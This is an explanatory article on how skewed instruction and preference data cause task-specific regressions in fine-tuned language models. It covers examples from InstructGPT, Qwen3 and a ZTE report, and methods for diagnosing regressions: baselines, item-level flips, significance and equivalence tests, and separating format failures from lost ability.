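# Task-specific regressions after fine-tuning: how skewed instruction and preference data cause them, and how they are diagnosed and repaired

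## How a model can get worse at some tasks while its average rises

A large language model is a program that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers build it in stages. Pre-training, by far the longest stage, fits the model to an enormous collection of text. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes using about 36 trillion tokens to pre-train a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The resulting base model continues documents well, but it needs further training, known as fine-tuning or post-training, to carry out requests reliably.

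Fine-tuning usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect prompts with example responses and train the model to make those responses more likely. Preference optimisation often follows, using prompts that each have a chosen and a rejected response. Training makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the most common method, trains the language model directly on these pairs. An older approach first trains a reward model on human rankings, then uses reinforcement learning to make high-reward responses more likely. The model at the start of each stage is called that stage's starting checkpoint.

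Developers check whether a training stage helped by running benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. They usually report an average over several benchmarks. The mixture of the training data is the set of sources and the share of each. Examples in a mixture vary in both subject matter and task format, meaning the form of the prompt and of the answer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, includes prompts in many formats. Three of them, shortened here, show how much formats can differ.

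| Format | Prompt | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| One-word label | A passage reports that a maglev train system is technically ready for commercial use. Can one conclude that maglev is in commercial use? | No |
| Short answer from a passage | A passage gives a city's population by age: 55.2% are 18 to 24, 15.3% are 25 to 44, 12.0% are under 18, and so on. Which age group is the second largest? | 25 to 44 |
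| Long free text | Write a short story about a bear who goes to the beach and befriends a seal. | A story of several paragraphs |

A few-shot prompt adds several solved examples before the real question; a zero-shot prompt has none.

A dataset is skewed when its balance of formats, subjects or response lengths doesn't suit the tasks somebody cares about. A dataset in which nearly half the prompts ask for stories and emails may match what customers want but be badly skewed for a developer whose product extracts short answers from contracts. After training on such data, a model can improve on most benchmarks, and on average, while its scores on others drop. A drop measured against a specific earlier checkpoint is called a regression.

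### One average, eleven scores

In June 2026 a team at the Chinese telecoms company ZTE released *NebulaExp-8B*, an unusually open account of post-training an 8-billion-parameter model. The team ran SFT on Qwen3-8B-Base with 150,000 examples (44,000 of mathematics, 17,000 of code and 89,000 of other text). It then compared the result with Alibaba's own Qwen3-8B in non-thinking mode, in which the model answers without first writing out long reasoning.

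| Benchmark | What it tests | Qwen3-8B | NebulaExp, after SFT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux | Multiple-choice knowledge | 86.23 | 84.07 | −2.16 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Hard science questions | 47.98 | 52.53 | +4.55 |
| C-Eval | Knowledge, in Chinese | 79.05 | 82.91 | +3.86 |
| LiveBench | Mixed tasks, from maths to language | 53.10 | 46.50 | −6.60 |
| IFEval | Obeying explicit instructions | 82.62 | 77.08 | −5.54 |
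| MATH-500 | Mathematics problems | 83.35 | 88.60 | +5.25 |
| AIME'24 | Competition mathematics | 29.17 | 44.17 | +15.00 |
| AIME'25 | Competition mathematics | 17.50 | 28.75 | +11.25 |
| AutoLogi | Logic puzzles | 76.91 | 81.08 | +4.17 |
| ZebraLogic | Logic-grid puzzles | 25.60 | 61.50 | +35.90 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | Programming | 23.65 | 23.65 | 0.00 |
| **Average** | | **55.01** | **60.99** | **+5.98** |

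Each benchmark counts for one eleventh of the average, so ZebraLogic's 35.90-point gain raises the average by 3.26 points, about 55% of the whole rise. Without ZebraLogic, the average of the other ten rises from 57.96 to 60.93, a gain of about 3 points instead of 6. Excluding the two AIME sets as well, which have only 30 questions each, leaves eight benchmarks with an average gain of 0.44 points. The three losses add up to 14.30 points but lower the overall average by only 1.30.

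Seven of the eleven scores rose, and the median difference is +4.17. But the size of the headline number depends heavily on a single puzzle set, ZebraLogic. ZTE's team discarded training examples that closely resembled any benchmark, but cautioned that some of the remaining general-text examples may still resemble ZebraLogic puzzles. The team left open how much of the improvement comes from leakage and how much from a general gain in reasoning.

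An average can also stay almost the same while the individual scores behind it change. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares OpenAI's GPT-4 base model with the version after reinforcement learning from human feedback, on the multiple-choice portions of a set of exams. The average rose from 73.7% to 74.0%, and OpenAI concluded that post-training had not substantially altered the model's capability. But the SAT mathematics score fell from 91.4% to 86.2%, and the score on a US chemistry olympiad paper rose from 51.7% to 63.3%. Some of that movement may be noise, since exams are short and differences of this size need a statistical test, but a stable average doesn't rule out real changes on individual exams.

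### Worse than what?

The Qwen3-8B in ZTE's comparison is Alibaba's finished model, not the base model ZTE started from. Alibaba trained that same base model on the outputs of much larger Qwen models, then fine-tuned it further to match the probabilities those models assign to each word. Qwen3-8B and NebulaExp therefore share a base model but differ in their later training.

The minus signs therefore show where ZTE's recipe produced a weaker model than Alibaba's, not where NebulaExp lost points during training. On IFEval, which tests how well a model follows explicit instructions, NebulaExp scored 5.54 points below Qwen3-8B's 82.62, but it had never scored 82.62 itself. The loss would still be real for a company replacing Qwen3-8B with NebulaExp. Finding out what ZTE's training damaged requires a comparison with Qwen3-8B-Base, which ZTE's table omits. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* reports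 76.17 for the base model on MMLU-Redux, with five solved examples in the prompt, while NebulaExp scored 84.07. The prompts differ, so the gap of 8 points is rough, but it suggests that ZTE's training raised this score. Neither document gives a base-model score for IFEval or LiveBench. A base model would probably do worse than NebulaExp on IFEval, since following instructions is most of what fine-tuning adds.

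Another problem with the baseline is that Alibaba and ZTE reported different scores for the same model, Qwen3-8B. Their published settings for generating answers largely match, except that Alibaba lists a penalty on words the model has already used and ZTE does not. On IFEval and LiveBench, Alibaba's figures (83.0 and 53.5) are within half a point of ZTE's. On MMLU-Redux, Alibaba reports 79.5 and ZTE 86.23, and NebulaExp would show a gain instead of a deficit against Alibaba's figure. On MATH-500, Alibaba's higher figure of 87.4 would shrink NebulaExp's gain from 5.25 points to 1.2. The deficits on IFEval and LiveBench therefore look solid, but the one on MMLU-Redux does not. Averaged over all eleven benchmarks, the two sets of figures differ by only 0.8 points (54.2 and 55.0).

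Successive checkpoints of one model give clearer evidence. Alibaba published scores for such a series from the larger Qwen3-32B in thinking mode, where the model writes out its reasoning. Between the end of reasoning training and the end of general training, its IFEval score rose from 73.0 to 85.0, while AIME'24 fell from 83.8 to 81.4 and LiveCodeBench from 68.4 to 65.7. Both drops are small, but they are regressions in the strict sense. The Qwen team conjectured that training on a broader range of general tasks had compromised the model's specialised abilities, and accepted this in exchange for versatility.

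Even a proper baseline shows only that a score fell, not why. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) compares base models with their instruction-tuned versions on mathematics and related benchmarks, and finds that the benefit of tuning larger models is mixed and often marginal. It also states that the comparison cannot isolate the cause, which might be the data mixture, the loss function, the preference training or formatting conventions.

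### The alignment tax

Researchers worried about such losses, usually called the alignment tax, before they had measured many of them. The term refers to the general ability a model loses when developers train it to follow instructions and preferences. It is slightly older than the InstructGPT paper, which people often credit for it. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) has a section on alignment "taxes" and "bonuses", which tests how coding scores change when a prompt asks the model to behave as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The prompt lowered the scores of small models but raised those of models with 13 and 52 billion parameters.

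The best-known measurements came a few months later from Ouyang and colleagues. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations by contractors, trained a reward model on the contractors' rankings, and then ran reinforcement learning with an algorithm called PPO. The contractors preferred the final 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 about 85% of the time, but scores dropped on several public language tasks. To counter this, the team mixed pre-training text back into the reinforcement learning, a variant they called PPO-ptx. The figures below are for the largest models.

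| Task and prompt | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions on a passage), few-shot | 69.75 | 65.90 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| SQuADv2, zero-shot | 64.30 | 57.67 | 43.68 | 59.85 |
| DROP (questions needing counting or comparison), few-shot | 35.27 | 35.85 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| DROP, zero-shot | 27.53 | 15.79 | 13.08 | 15.23 |
| French to English, few-shot | 39.93 | 35.07 | 26.58 | 36.76 |
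| French to English, zero-shot | 38.92 | 36.90 | 24.16 | 34.28 |

In outline, PPO-ptx trains the model to maximise

reward − β × (drift from the SFT model) + γ × (log-probability of pre-training text).

The β term penalises responses that are improbable under the SFT model. The γ term rewards the model for still predicting ordinary text well, and plain PPO sets it to zero. Setting γ to 27.8 recovered most of the lost performance and hardly changed the contractors' preferences. On the smallest model, raising β alone to 100 times its default did not fully restore the scores on SQuADv2 and DROP.

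The zero-shot DROP row is unusual. Nearly all of that loss appears at SFT, before any reinforcement learning, and PPO-ptx recovers very little of it. Yet with four solved examples in the prompt, the same SFT model scores as well as GPT-3, so SFT did not remove the skill of answering DROP questions. Plausibly, after SFT the model gave the short answers that the scoring rule expects only when the prompt contained examples of them.

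In the few-shot rows, reinforcement learning caused most of the decline. In more recent experiments centred on mathematics, however, *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that SFT lowered scores on six non-mathematical benchmarks by 4 to 8 points on average, while reinforcement learning left them about the same. The two studies used different training data and rewards, so neither refutes the other, but together they make it hard to attribute the losses to one type of training.

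The use of the term "alignment tax" has also changed. ZTE applies it to its IFEval deficit, even though the training was aimed at reasoning and the ability that worsened was instruction following.

### Skew, forgetting and overfitting

Catastrophic forgetting is the broad name for what happens when training on something new destroys an ability the model had before. The term doesn't specify why this happens. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (Kim, Lian and colleagues, 2026) treats the alignment tax as one form of forgetting and measures it as the average score on general benchmarks before preference training minus the average afterwards. This is a reasonable summary, but like any average, it can hide losses on individual tasks. With Qwen3-8B as the "before" model, ZTE's eleven scores give an alignment tax of about −6 points, which would indicate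 no forgetting despite the deficits on IFEval and LiveBench.

Overfitting is a narrower failure, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same kind. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (Jin, Luan and colleagues, 2025) separates the two problems using a card game in which the player combines four cards to make 24. In training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. The model was tested on fresh hands under that rule and under a changed rule that made them 11, 12 and 13. Accuracy under the changed rule peaked early in SFT and then declined. Accuracy on fresh hands under the original rule kept rising, which rules out overfitting in the usual sense and means that a developer who tested only on held-out data from the training distribution would have missed the decline. Outside the game, as SFT on reasoning data continued, the mathematics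 average of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 59.68 to 62.47, while its IFEval score fell from 61.37 to 52.13.

Ouyang and colleagues found that their SFT models overfitted after one pass through the data, as measured by loss on held-out examples, but that more passes still improved human ratings.

Skewed data is one possible cause of a regression. This can be tested by changing the shares in the mixture while holding the rest of the training fixed. If skew is the cause, the lost score should move. ZTE has some evidence of this sort, because adding examples dedicated to instruction following brought IFEval back to 82.26. Skew can also lower a score without any forgetting. In *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), preference pairs that favoured long responses taught a model to ignore an instruction to answer with a single letter. Forgetting can also come from training that runs too long or changes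 the model too much, whatever the balance of the data.

InstructGPT shows how hard it is to tell afterward whether a regression came from skewed data or from forgetting with another cause. When contractors sorted its customer prompts by type, 45.6% asked for open-ended generation and only 2.6% for answers drawn from a supplied text, which is the format of SQuADv2 and DROP. More than 96% of the data was in English, and translation from French got much worse. This pattern is consistent with skew as the cause. But the fix that worked was general pre-training text, which would help against forgetting of almost any origin. The paper does not report an experiment that isolates skew by adding more passage questions and translations to the mixture and changing nothing else.

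## Establishing that a task really got worse

InstructGPT's largest losses ran to about 20 points, which nobody would mistake for noise. Most suspected regressions are a few points on one benchmark, and a developer has to show that such a fall is real before asking whether skewed data caused it. The work goes in this order:

1. Fix the baseline checkpoint, along with the prompts, decoding settings and scoring rule.
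2. Evaluate after every training stage, not only at the end.
3. Report each task separately.
4. Count the items lost and the items gained.
5. On multiple-choice tasks, allow for lucky guesses.
6. Test the difference. To claim that a skill survived, test it against a margin chosen beforehand.

### The baseline, and a score after every stage

The natural baseline is the checkpoint from which the suspected stage started, because the difference then measures that stage alone. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, studied preference optimisation and therefore compared each final model with the SFT checkpoint it started from. This comparison cannot show whether SFT had already damaged anything. Measuring the total damage from post-training also requires a comparison with the base model.

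Base models are hard to compare with the models trained from them because they often don't answer in the requested format. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, had this problem with models given extra pre-training on code or mathematics. These models seemed to have forgotten a great deal when tested with the zero-shot chat prompt that suits finished assistants, partly because they put their answers inside code. A few-shot prompt that showed the format removed much of the apparent loss. The scoring rule matters at least as much. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, raised one model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 23.2% to 56.6% by changing only the filter that extracts the answer from the model's output.

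Scoring a model after every training stage shows at which stage its performance dropped. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) provides a clear example using OLMo-2, whose developers released the full training pipeline. The task is to answer at random according to stated odds, for instance A 70% of the time and B 30%. Jang and colleagues prompted the model 200 times for each of five sets of odds and measured the total variation distance between the answers and the target, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. A perfect match scores 0, while a model that always answers A when the odds are 70/30 scores (0.3 + 0.3)/2 = 0.30.

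| OLMo-2 checkpoint | Mean distance from the stated odds | Change from the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.236 | |
| After SFT | 0.321 | +0.085 |
| After DPO | 0.411 | +0.090 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.442 | +0.031 |

The error nearly doubled from the first row to the last. The intermediate rows are needed to see that SFT and DPO contributed about equally to the increase and that reinforcement learning, here on problems with checkable answers, added much less.

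These results do not show that skew caused the loss, because Jang and colleagues did not vary the data mixture at any stage. They did rule out the idea that any further training does the damage. Qwen2.5-Coder, which was trained on trillions more tokens of non-instruction text, scored 0.168 against its base model's 0.203, while the instruction-tuned version of the same base scored 0.540. When they scaled the weight changes from SFT up and down, the error rose and fell with them. These findings tie the loss to instruction training but do not identify which property of the data matters. Most instruction data gives one response per prompt, which might teach a model to settle on a single answer even if the formats are well balanced.

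The underlying knowledge is not necessarily lost, either. GPT-4o, an instruction-tuned model from OpenAI, had a mean error of 0.52 when it drew one answer at a time and 0.03 when it wrote out the probabilities.

### Each task on its own line

Separate reporting matters more as the number of tasks grows. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) combines 28 existing benchmarks and 52 metrics into an evaluation with three groups. "CAN" covers what a model can do under good prompting, such as recalling facts, reasoning and working in several languages. "WILL" covers what it does by default, including how readily it refuses and how long its answers are. "HOW" covers execution: following instructions, keeping to an output format, calling tools and citing sources.

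In one case, a Qwen model with 80 billion parameters lost 16.4% on its multilingual score after further training on legal data, but gained 0.4% on MMLU-Pro (a hard multiple-choice test of knowledge) and 0.7% on IFEval. Anyone who checked only MMLU-Pro and IFEval would have missed the regression.

These percentages are relative to the baseline score, so a fall from 50 to 45 points counts as −10%. The baseline is the instruction-tuned model as released, since most companies adapt such a model instead of starting from a base model. Thede and colleagues trained seven such models, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, on legal or medical data mixtures, using SFT, DPO, or SFT followed by DPO. They evaluated each resulting model three times.

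SFT did far more damage than DPO, with an average change of −12.66% against −2.43%. Because the two methods had used different data, the team retrained DPO under matched conditions, but its average change was still only −2.71%. So, at least in this setting, the gap between the methods isn't mainly due to the composition of their data. Model families differed widely around these averages, as these results for SFT on legal data show.

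| Change after SFT on legal data | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | −13.5% | −2.1% | −2.9% |
| Coverage of the relevant information | −14.1% | −0.9% | −18.5% |
| Length of answers | −35.8% | −3.4% | −39.3% |
| Use of lists, tables and other formatting | −41.3% | −6.9% | −46.5% |

Fine-tuning on the same data mixture lowered Llama's instruction-following score by 13.5% and Qwen's by 2.1%, so the data alone cannot explain the size of a regression.

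The last two rows are also a reason to use the word "forgetting" with some care. A law firm may prefer shorter answers with fewer bullet points, and Thede and colleagues accept that some of these changes are trade-offs, not harm. But the average includes these changes along with the lost multilingual ability.

Adding DPO after SFT recovered part of the performance lost during SFT. Llama's instruction-following deficit shrank from 13.5% to 1.7%, and its coverage went from 14.1% below the original model to 4.8% above it. If the team had evaluated only after DPO, it would have missed both the large loss and the large recovery.

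### Items lost and items gained

A single task's score is also an average, so it can hide changes on individual questions. Suppose a model answers 200 four-option questions before and after fine-tuning and gets 140 right both times.

| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right before** | 116 | 24 | 140 |
| **Wrong before** | 24 | 36 | 60 |
| **Total** | 140 | 60 | 200 |

The model scores 70% both times, but 24 of its answers went from right to wrong and 24 from wrong to right. If the losses are all in contract law and the gains all in algebra, a legal publisher has a serious problem that can't be seen in the overall score.

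Harmon and colleagues call the share of all items that go from right to wrong "forgetting" and the share that go from wrong to right "backward transfer". Both are 12% here, and the change in accuracy is always backward transfer minus forgetting. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) divides the losses by the number of items the old model got right, which would give a negative flip rate of 24/140, or 17.1%. The two figures describe the same losses, so a report has to specify the denominator.

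Cancellation of this kind is common. Singh gathered 1,707 published comparisons between models and copies compressed by storing the weights at lower precision. The two accuracies were identical in 145 of these comparisons, but in 128 of those 145 the models got different questions right. Compression changes a model less than fine-tuning does, so there is little reason to expect less cancellation after fine-tuning.

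Some score changes are noise. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, ran an unchanged 8-billion-parameter Llama model twice with the same command and no deliberate randomness, and 1.3% of the 25,282 scores flipped. Small rounding differences can be enough to change a generated answer. Different hardware or serving software raised the flip rate to as much as 2.8%. Scoring the baseline twice is therefore worthwhile, because it shows how many scores flip when nothing has changed.

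Repeated sampling filters out more of the noise. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked successive versions of the same model family 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times each, and counted a question as changed only when its success rate moved by more than measurement error could explain. Qwen3-8B scored 2.8 points higher on average than Qwen2.5-7B, but while it did reliably better on 306 questions, it did reliably worse on 254.

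For a pair of Llama versions, Cacioli compared this method with the usual single run, in which the model always picks its most probable next token. The single run flagged 329 questions as changed, but 83 of them had not changed reliably. It also missed 179 of the 425 questions that had changed reliably. Cacioli estimated that three samples per question would have been enough for a reliability of 0.90, so this precaution takes little compute on a small benchmark.

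### Allowing for guesses

A model that guesses at random on a four-option question is right a quarter of the time. It may guess correctly before training and wrongly afterwards, which looks like forgetting even though the model never learned the answer. Harmon and colleagues correct for this by assuming that, on each item, the model either has learned the answer or guesses uniformly among the *k* options.

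Let *a* be the accuracy before training and *b* the accuracy after it. Wrong answers are then the unlucky guesses, so the share of lucky ones before training is (1 − *a*)/(*k* − 1). To be lost by chance, an item must be a lucky guess before and wrong after:

chance forgetting = [(1 − *a*)/(*k* − 1)] × (1 − *b*)

adjusted forgetting = observed forgetting − chance forgetting, or zero if that is negative

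Chance backward transfer is (1 − *a*) × (1 − *b*)/(*k* − 1), which equals chance forgetting. In the example above, *a* = *b* = 0.7 and *k* = 4. The lucky guesses before training are 0.3/3 = 10% of the items, and chance forgetting is 0.10 × 0.30 = 3%. Adjusted forgetting is 12% − 3% = 9%, or 18 questions instead of 24, and adjusted backward transfer is also 9%. Under the same assumption, 20 of the model's 140 correct answers before training were lucky guesses, so it could have forgotten at most the other 120, or 60% of the test.

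The correction can be too small. Suppose a model knows the same 120 questions before and after fine-tuning and guesses afresh at the other 80. Of its 20 lucky guesses, about 15 would turn out wrong the second time, but the formula removes only 6 because it multiplies by the error rate on the whole test (30%) instead of the error rate on guessed questions (75%). If the model made the same guesses each time, it would lose none of the 20, and the correction would be too large. Harmon and colleagues checked their measure against a stricter one, which counts an item only when two runs with different random seeds agree, and found the same overall trends.

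The study applied the measure to nearly 30 pairs of models, each consisting of a model before and after some form of further training, on about 100 sub-benchmarks. It describes forgetting below 10% as low, from 10% to 20% as moderate, and above 20% as high.

- Instruction tuning of base models caused low to moderate forgetting, worst in questions about culture and general knowledge, with clear gains in mathematics. Larger models forgot less.
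- Training base models to reason caused similar forgetting and larger gains.
- Reasoning training on small datasets, starting from an instruction-tuned model, changed little in either direction outside mathematics.
- With large datasets the results varied, and no single factor explained them. Models trained on only one or two domains tended to forget more than models trained on a broad mix.

The last result fits the idea that skewed data causes regressions, but it compares models released by other teams, which differ in starting checkpoint and amount of data as well as in breadth. Some of the measured forgetting also came from format errors, as when one set of coding models answered with a number although the question asked for the letter beside it. The adjusted measure corrects for chance but not for these errors, and Harmon and colleagues point out that it can count as forgotten knowledge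 that the model still has but no longer produces on request.

They saw no systematic difference in forgetting between SFT and reinforcement learning, whereas Thede and colleagues found a wide gap between SFT and DPO. The comparisons differ because the first involved reinforcement learning on reasoning problems and the second involved DPO on preference pairs. Thede and colleagues also trained every model themselves under one configuration, so their result is better controlled, though it covers only further training of already finished models.

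### Testing for a loss

If training had no effect on accuracy, an item whose result changed would be as likely to be a gain as a loss. Kübler and colleagues therefore ignore the items on which the two models agree and calculate the probability of seeing at least as many losses if each remaining item were decided by a fair coin flip. This is a one-sided, exact version of McNemar's test (1947).

When a model falls from 140 to 128 correct answers out of 200, a drop of 6 points, the evidence that it got worse depends on how many individual answers changed. If it lost 14 items and gained 2, the probability of so many losses by chance is about 0.002. If it lost 30 and gained 18, the probability is 0.056, which misses the usual 5% threshold. Distinguishing these cases requires item-level results, not just the two accuracies. Many comparisons instead treat the two scores as independent, which usually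 overstates the uncertainty because both models answered the same questions. Kübler and colleagues estimate that, for typical compressed models, the overstatement is a factor of about 2.2, enough to dismiss many real losses as noise.

Testing many tasks makes false alarms more likely. Across 20 unaffected tasks, a 5% threshold gives a 64% chance of at least one. Pooling all the items into a single test avoids this and works well when a loss is spread across tasks. Regressions from skewed data are more likely to fall on one or two formats, and for those Kübler and colleagues offer a "max drop" test. It takes the task with the most striking excess of losses, then simulates fair coin flips for every task to see how often the worst simulated task looks as bad.

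The choice of test can change the conclusion. For one compressed Llama model whose overall accuracy fell by 0.11 points, the pooled test gave a p-value of 0.21 and the max drop test gave 0.014, so only the max drop test flagged the model.

All of these tests compare two particular checkpoints, so they can't show whether the same recipe would cause the same regression with another random seed. A claim about a recipe needs several training runs.

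### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

When a test finds no significant loss, the skill may have survived, or the evaluation may have been too small or too noisy to detect the damage. With only 30 questions, even a large drop in accuracy can fail to reach statistical significance.

*MoE-Sieve* (Manzoni, 2026) compared a fine-tuning method that updates only part of a model with the standard method, over eight random seeds. On Spider, a benchmark for writing database queries, the mean difference was +0.30 points, and an ordinary test found no significant difference (*p* = 0.77). But the 95% interval ran from −2.04 to +2.64, so the data were compatible with a difference of more than 2 points. Manzoni could therefore conclude that the methods were equivalent to within 3 points, but not to within 2.

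With enough questions, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, reports statistically significant differences between the languages for four models. The largest is 4.8 points, well inside the benchmark's margin of 10.

The standard way to show that a difference is small is to use two one-sided tests, known as TOST. The developer first fixes a margin *m*, the largest change that would not matter in use. One test checks whether a true change of −*m* or worse can be rejected, and the other does the same for a change of +*m* or more. If both are rejected at the 5% level, the developer can conclude that the change lies within the margin. An easier, equivalent method is to check that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −*m* and +*m*. An interval that contains zero but extends beyond either limit does not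 show that the change is small.

Yuan applied this to a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with a form of DPO on questions about company filings. One task was to extract a stock ticker, a section and a date from a passage. The SFT checkpoint got 97.5% of 160 items right. Yuan had set the margin at 5 points, or 8 items, and ran the training with eight random seeds. The score changed by 0.00, −3.12, +0.62, +0.62, +1.25, −2.50, −3.75 and +2.50 points.

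- The mean change is −0.55 points and the standard deviation is 2.28.
- The standard error is 2.28/√8 = 0.81.
- For eight runs, the multiplier for a 90% interval is 1.895, so the half-width is 1.895 × 0.81 = 1.53.
- The interval is −0.55 ± 1.53, which runs from −2.07 to +0.98 before rounding.

The whole interval lies between −5 and +5, so extraction performance was preserved to within 5 points. That conclusion depends on the margin, since the same eight runs would have narrowly failed the test with a margin of 2 points. A developer who had trained only once might have reported a loss of 3.75 points or a gain of 2.50, depending on the seed.

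All eight models answered the same 160 questions, so the variation between seeds doesn't capture the uncertainty from the choice of questions. Yuan therefore also required an interval computed by resampling the questions to lie inside the margin, and it did (−1.80 to +0.86). Over the eight runs, the models gave 22 wrong answers to questions the baseline had got right and 15 right answers to questions it had missed. The baseline had missed only 4 of the 160 questions, which left little room for gains. The same training lowered the score on another task by about 30 points, so the finding of equivalence applies only to the task tested.

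Fixing the margin beforehand matters because almost any result can pass if researchers choose the margin after seeing the data. Yuan set it at 5 points after a pilot on two of the eight seeds and before running the other six, and the result also passes on those six alone. Yuan acknowledges that choosing that value was still a judgment.

The number of questions limits how tight a margin can be. For a single pair of checkpoints, Singh gives the number an evaluation needs as

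*n* = (2.486 × √*d* / *m*)²

where *d* is the share of items on which the two models disagree. This gives the test an 80% chance of success if the true difference is zero. At the typical disagreement among Singh's compressed models, 12%, a margin of 2 points takes 1,855 questions, and halving the margin takes four times as many. With one answer per question, a 30-question AIME set could support no margin tighter than about 16 points. Fine-tuning may well change more answers than compression does, in which case the requirement goes up.

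## Telling a format failure from a lost ability

A benchmark score can drop by a statistically significant amount even when the model has lost no ability. Suppose a question asks for the capital of Australia, with the options A) Sydney, B) Canberra and C) Melbourne, and the model must finish with "The answer is" and a letter. After fine-tuning, the scoring program might reject a response for any of four reasons.

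| Response | Problem | Where to start the repair |
|---|---|---|
| "The answer is (B)" | The answer is right, but the scorer can't read the brackets | The scoring program |
| "It must be Canberra" | The model ignored the requested format | The prompt, or the format of the training examples |
| Four paragraphs of history that stop in mid-sentence | The response hit the token limit | The limit, then whatever made the answers longer |
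| "The answer is A" | The answer is wrong | The training data or method |

Only the wrong answer is direct evidence of a lost ability. The unfinished response could be a format failure or a lost ability, because we don't know what the model would have written next. Retraining on geography would not fix the brackets or the missing letter.

Reading, sorting and rescoring the failures need only the saved outputs, so those checks come first. The later ones mean running the model again.

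### Reading and sorting the failures

Reading a few dozen failed responses can quickly show whether a model has lost an ability or is only getting the format wrong. In *Procedural-skill SFT across capacity tiers* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0 out of 200 before fine-tuning. Spot checks found correct reasoning in its responses, but most tasks required a last line beginning with "ANSWER:", which the model did not reliably write. A baseline of zero also can't be used to detect regressions, because the score can't go any lower.

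Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, found several such problems after fine-tuning models to reason in Greek. Their prompts asked for a final answer line, but the scorer searched the whole response and took the last option it found. A model that answered B and then explained why C was wrong was marked as answering C. Bugs like this can hide a regression or create a false one. This one penalised wordy models and gave the fine-tuned model a false lead of 29.8 points on one test.

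The scorer also misread Greek numbers. It read 114.200, the Greek way of writing 114,200, as 114.2, and it read 3,5 (three and a half) as 35. The second error can cause the scorer to mark a wrong answer as correct, so the sample should include responses that the scorer accepted. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) describes a check of this kind on 500 responses from different tasks and model families. The parser extracted an answer from 98.7% of them, with a false positive rate of 0.9%.

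A scorer can fail to extract an answer because the response is in the wrong format. On MATH, a set of competition problems, *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) traces most extraction failures to responses without the required boxed answer, not to parser errors.

Truncated responses are easy to count because they end at the token limit. In *CantoneseLLM v2*, a quarter of one model's benchmark responses reached the limit after SFT. Rerunning some of these with a higher limit shows whether the model would have finished. The same limit can also be tighter for one checkpoint than another. In Kirouane and Petrocheilos's models, Greek took 2.3 to 2.5 times as many tokens per word as English, so a model that switches to reasoning in Greek reaches the limit after far fewer words.

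Once the failures are sorted, dropping the unreadable responses and calculating accuracy on the rest is risky if training changes the share that are unreadable. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* drops them, which is harmless when they make up only 1.3% of responses. Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026), in *InstructReplay*, fine-tuned three small instruction-tuned models on short answers stating new facts, using technical documents or biomedical articles. These are the pooled results on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 mostly reasoning tasks.

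| | Correct | Readable but wrong | Unreadable | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 1,154 | 370 | 96 | 71.2% |
| After fine-tuning | 571 | 328 | 721 | 35.2% |

Accuracy fell by 36 points. Among readable responses it fell only a third as much, from 75.7% to 63.5%, but the questions that still got readable responses may be unusually easy or hard. If all 721 unreadable responses contained the right answer, true accuracy after fine-tuning would be 79.8%, higher than before. It is therefore unclear from these counts how much reasoning ability the models lost, and most of the drop needs further checking.

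A format problem can also look like a weakness in one subject. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) lists how often a pattern-matching parser failed on different models and benchmarks. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the parser failed 5.2% of the time on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, and 47.4% of the time on MMLU-Pro.

### "1" and "Item 1"

Yuan's study of company filings shows what rescoring can do. In the extraction task, the ticker, section and date had to be in JSON, a structured text format that other software can read. The scorer put each output into one of four classes, checking in this order:

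1. **Format break:** the output is not valid JSON with the required fields.
2. **Pass:** the fields match the reference, apart from trivial differences such as capitals and spacing.
3. **Surface form:** the fields match after the scorer normalises the name of the section.
4. **Semantic error:** the fields still don't match.

Accuracy is the share of outputs classed as "pass" or "surface form". The scorer reduces each section name to its number and any attached letter, so "Item 7A" and "7A" count as the same. It keeps the letter because Items 7 and 7A are different sections of a filing.

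About halfway through preference training, mean extraction accuracy over eight runs was 0.616 under strict matching and 0.988 after normalisation. In one run, strict matching rejected 72 of the 160 outputs, but 69 of those were correct apart from their format, such as "1" instead of "Item 1". The share of outputs with only this kind of error ranged from 3% to 77% across runs at that checkpoint, and the average share fell from 37% to 9% by the end of training. A developer using only strict matching would have concluded that the model had lost much of its extraction ability and then mostly regained it, when the ability had hardly changed.

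Yuan wrote the normalisation rule after seeing the apparent collapse in a pilot, then froze it before the main experiment for the same reason the equivalence margin was frozen.

The diagnosis using the same four classes was very different for the routing task, in which the model had to assign one of five labels to a query. The model's accuracy on this task was 93.75% before preference training.

| Routing task, mean of eight runs | Correct | Wrong label | Format break |
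|---|---|---|---|
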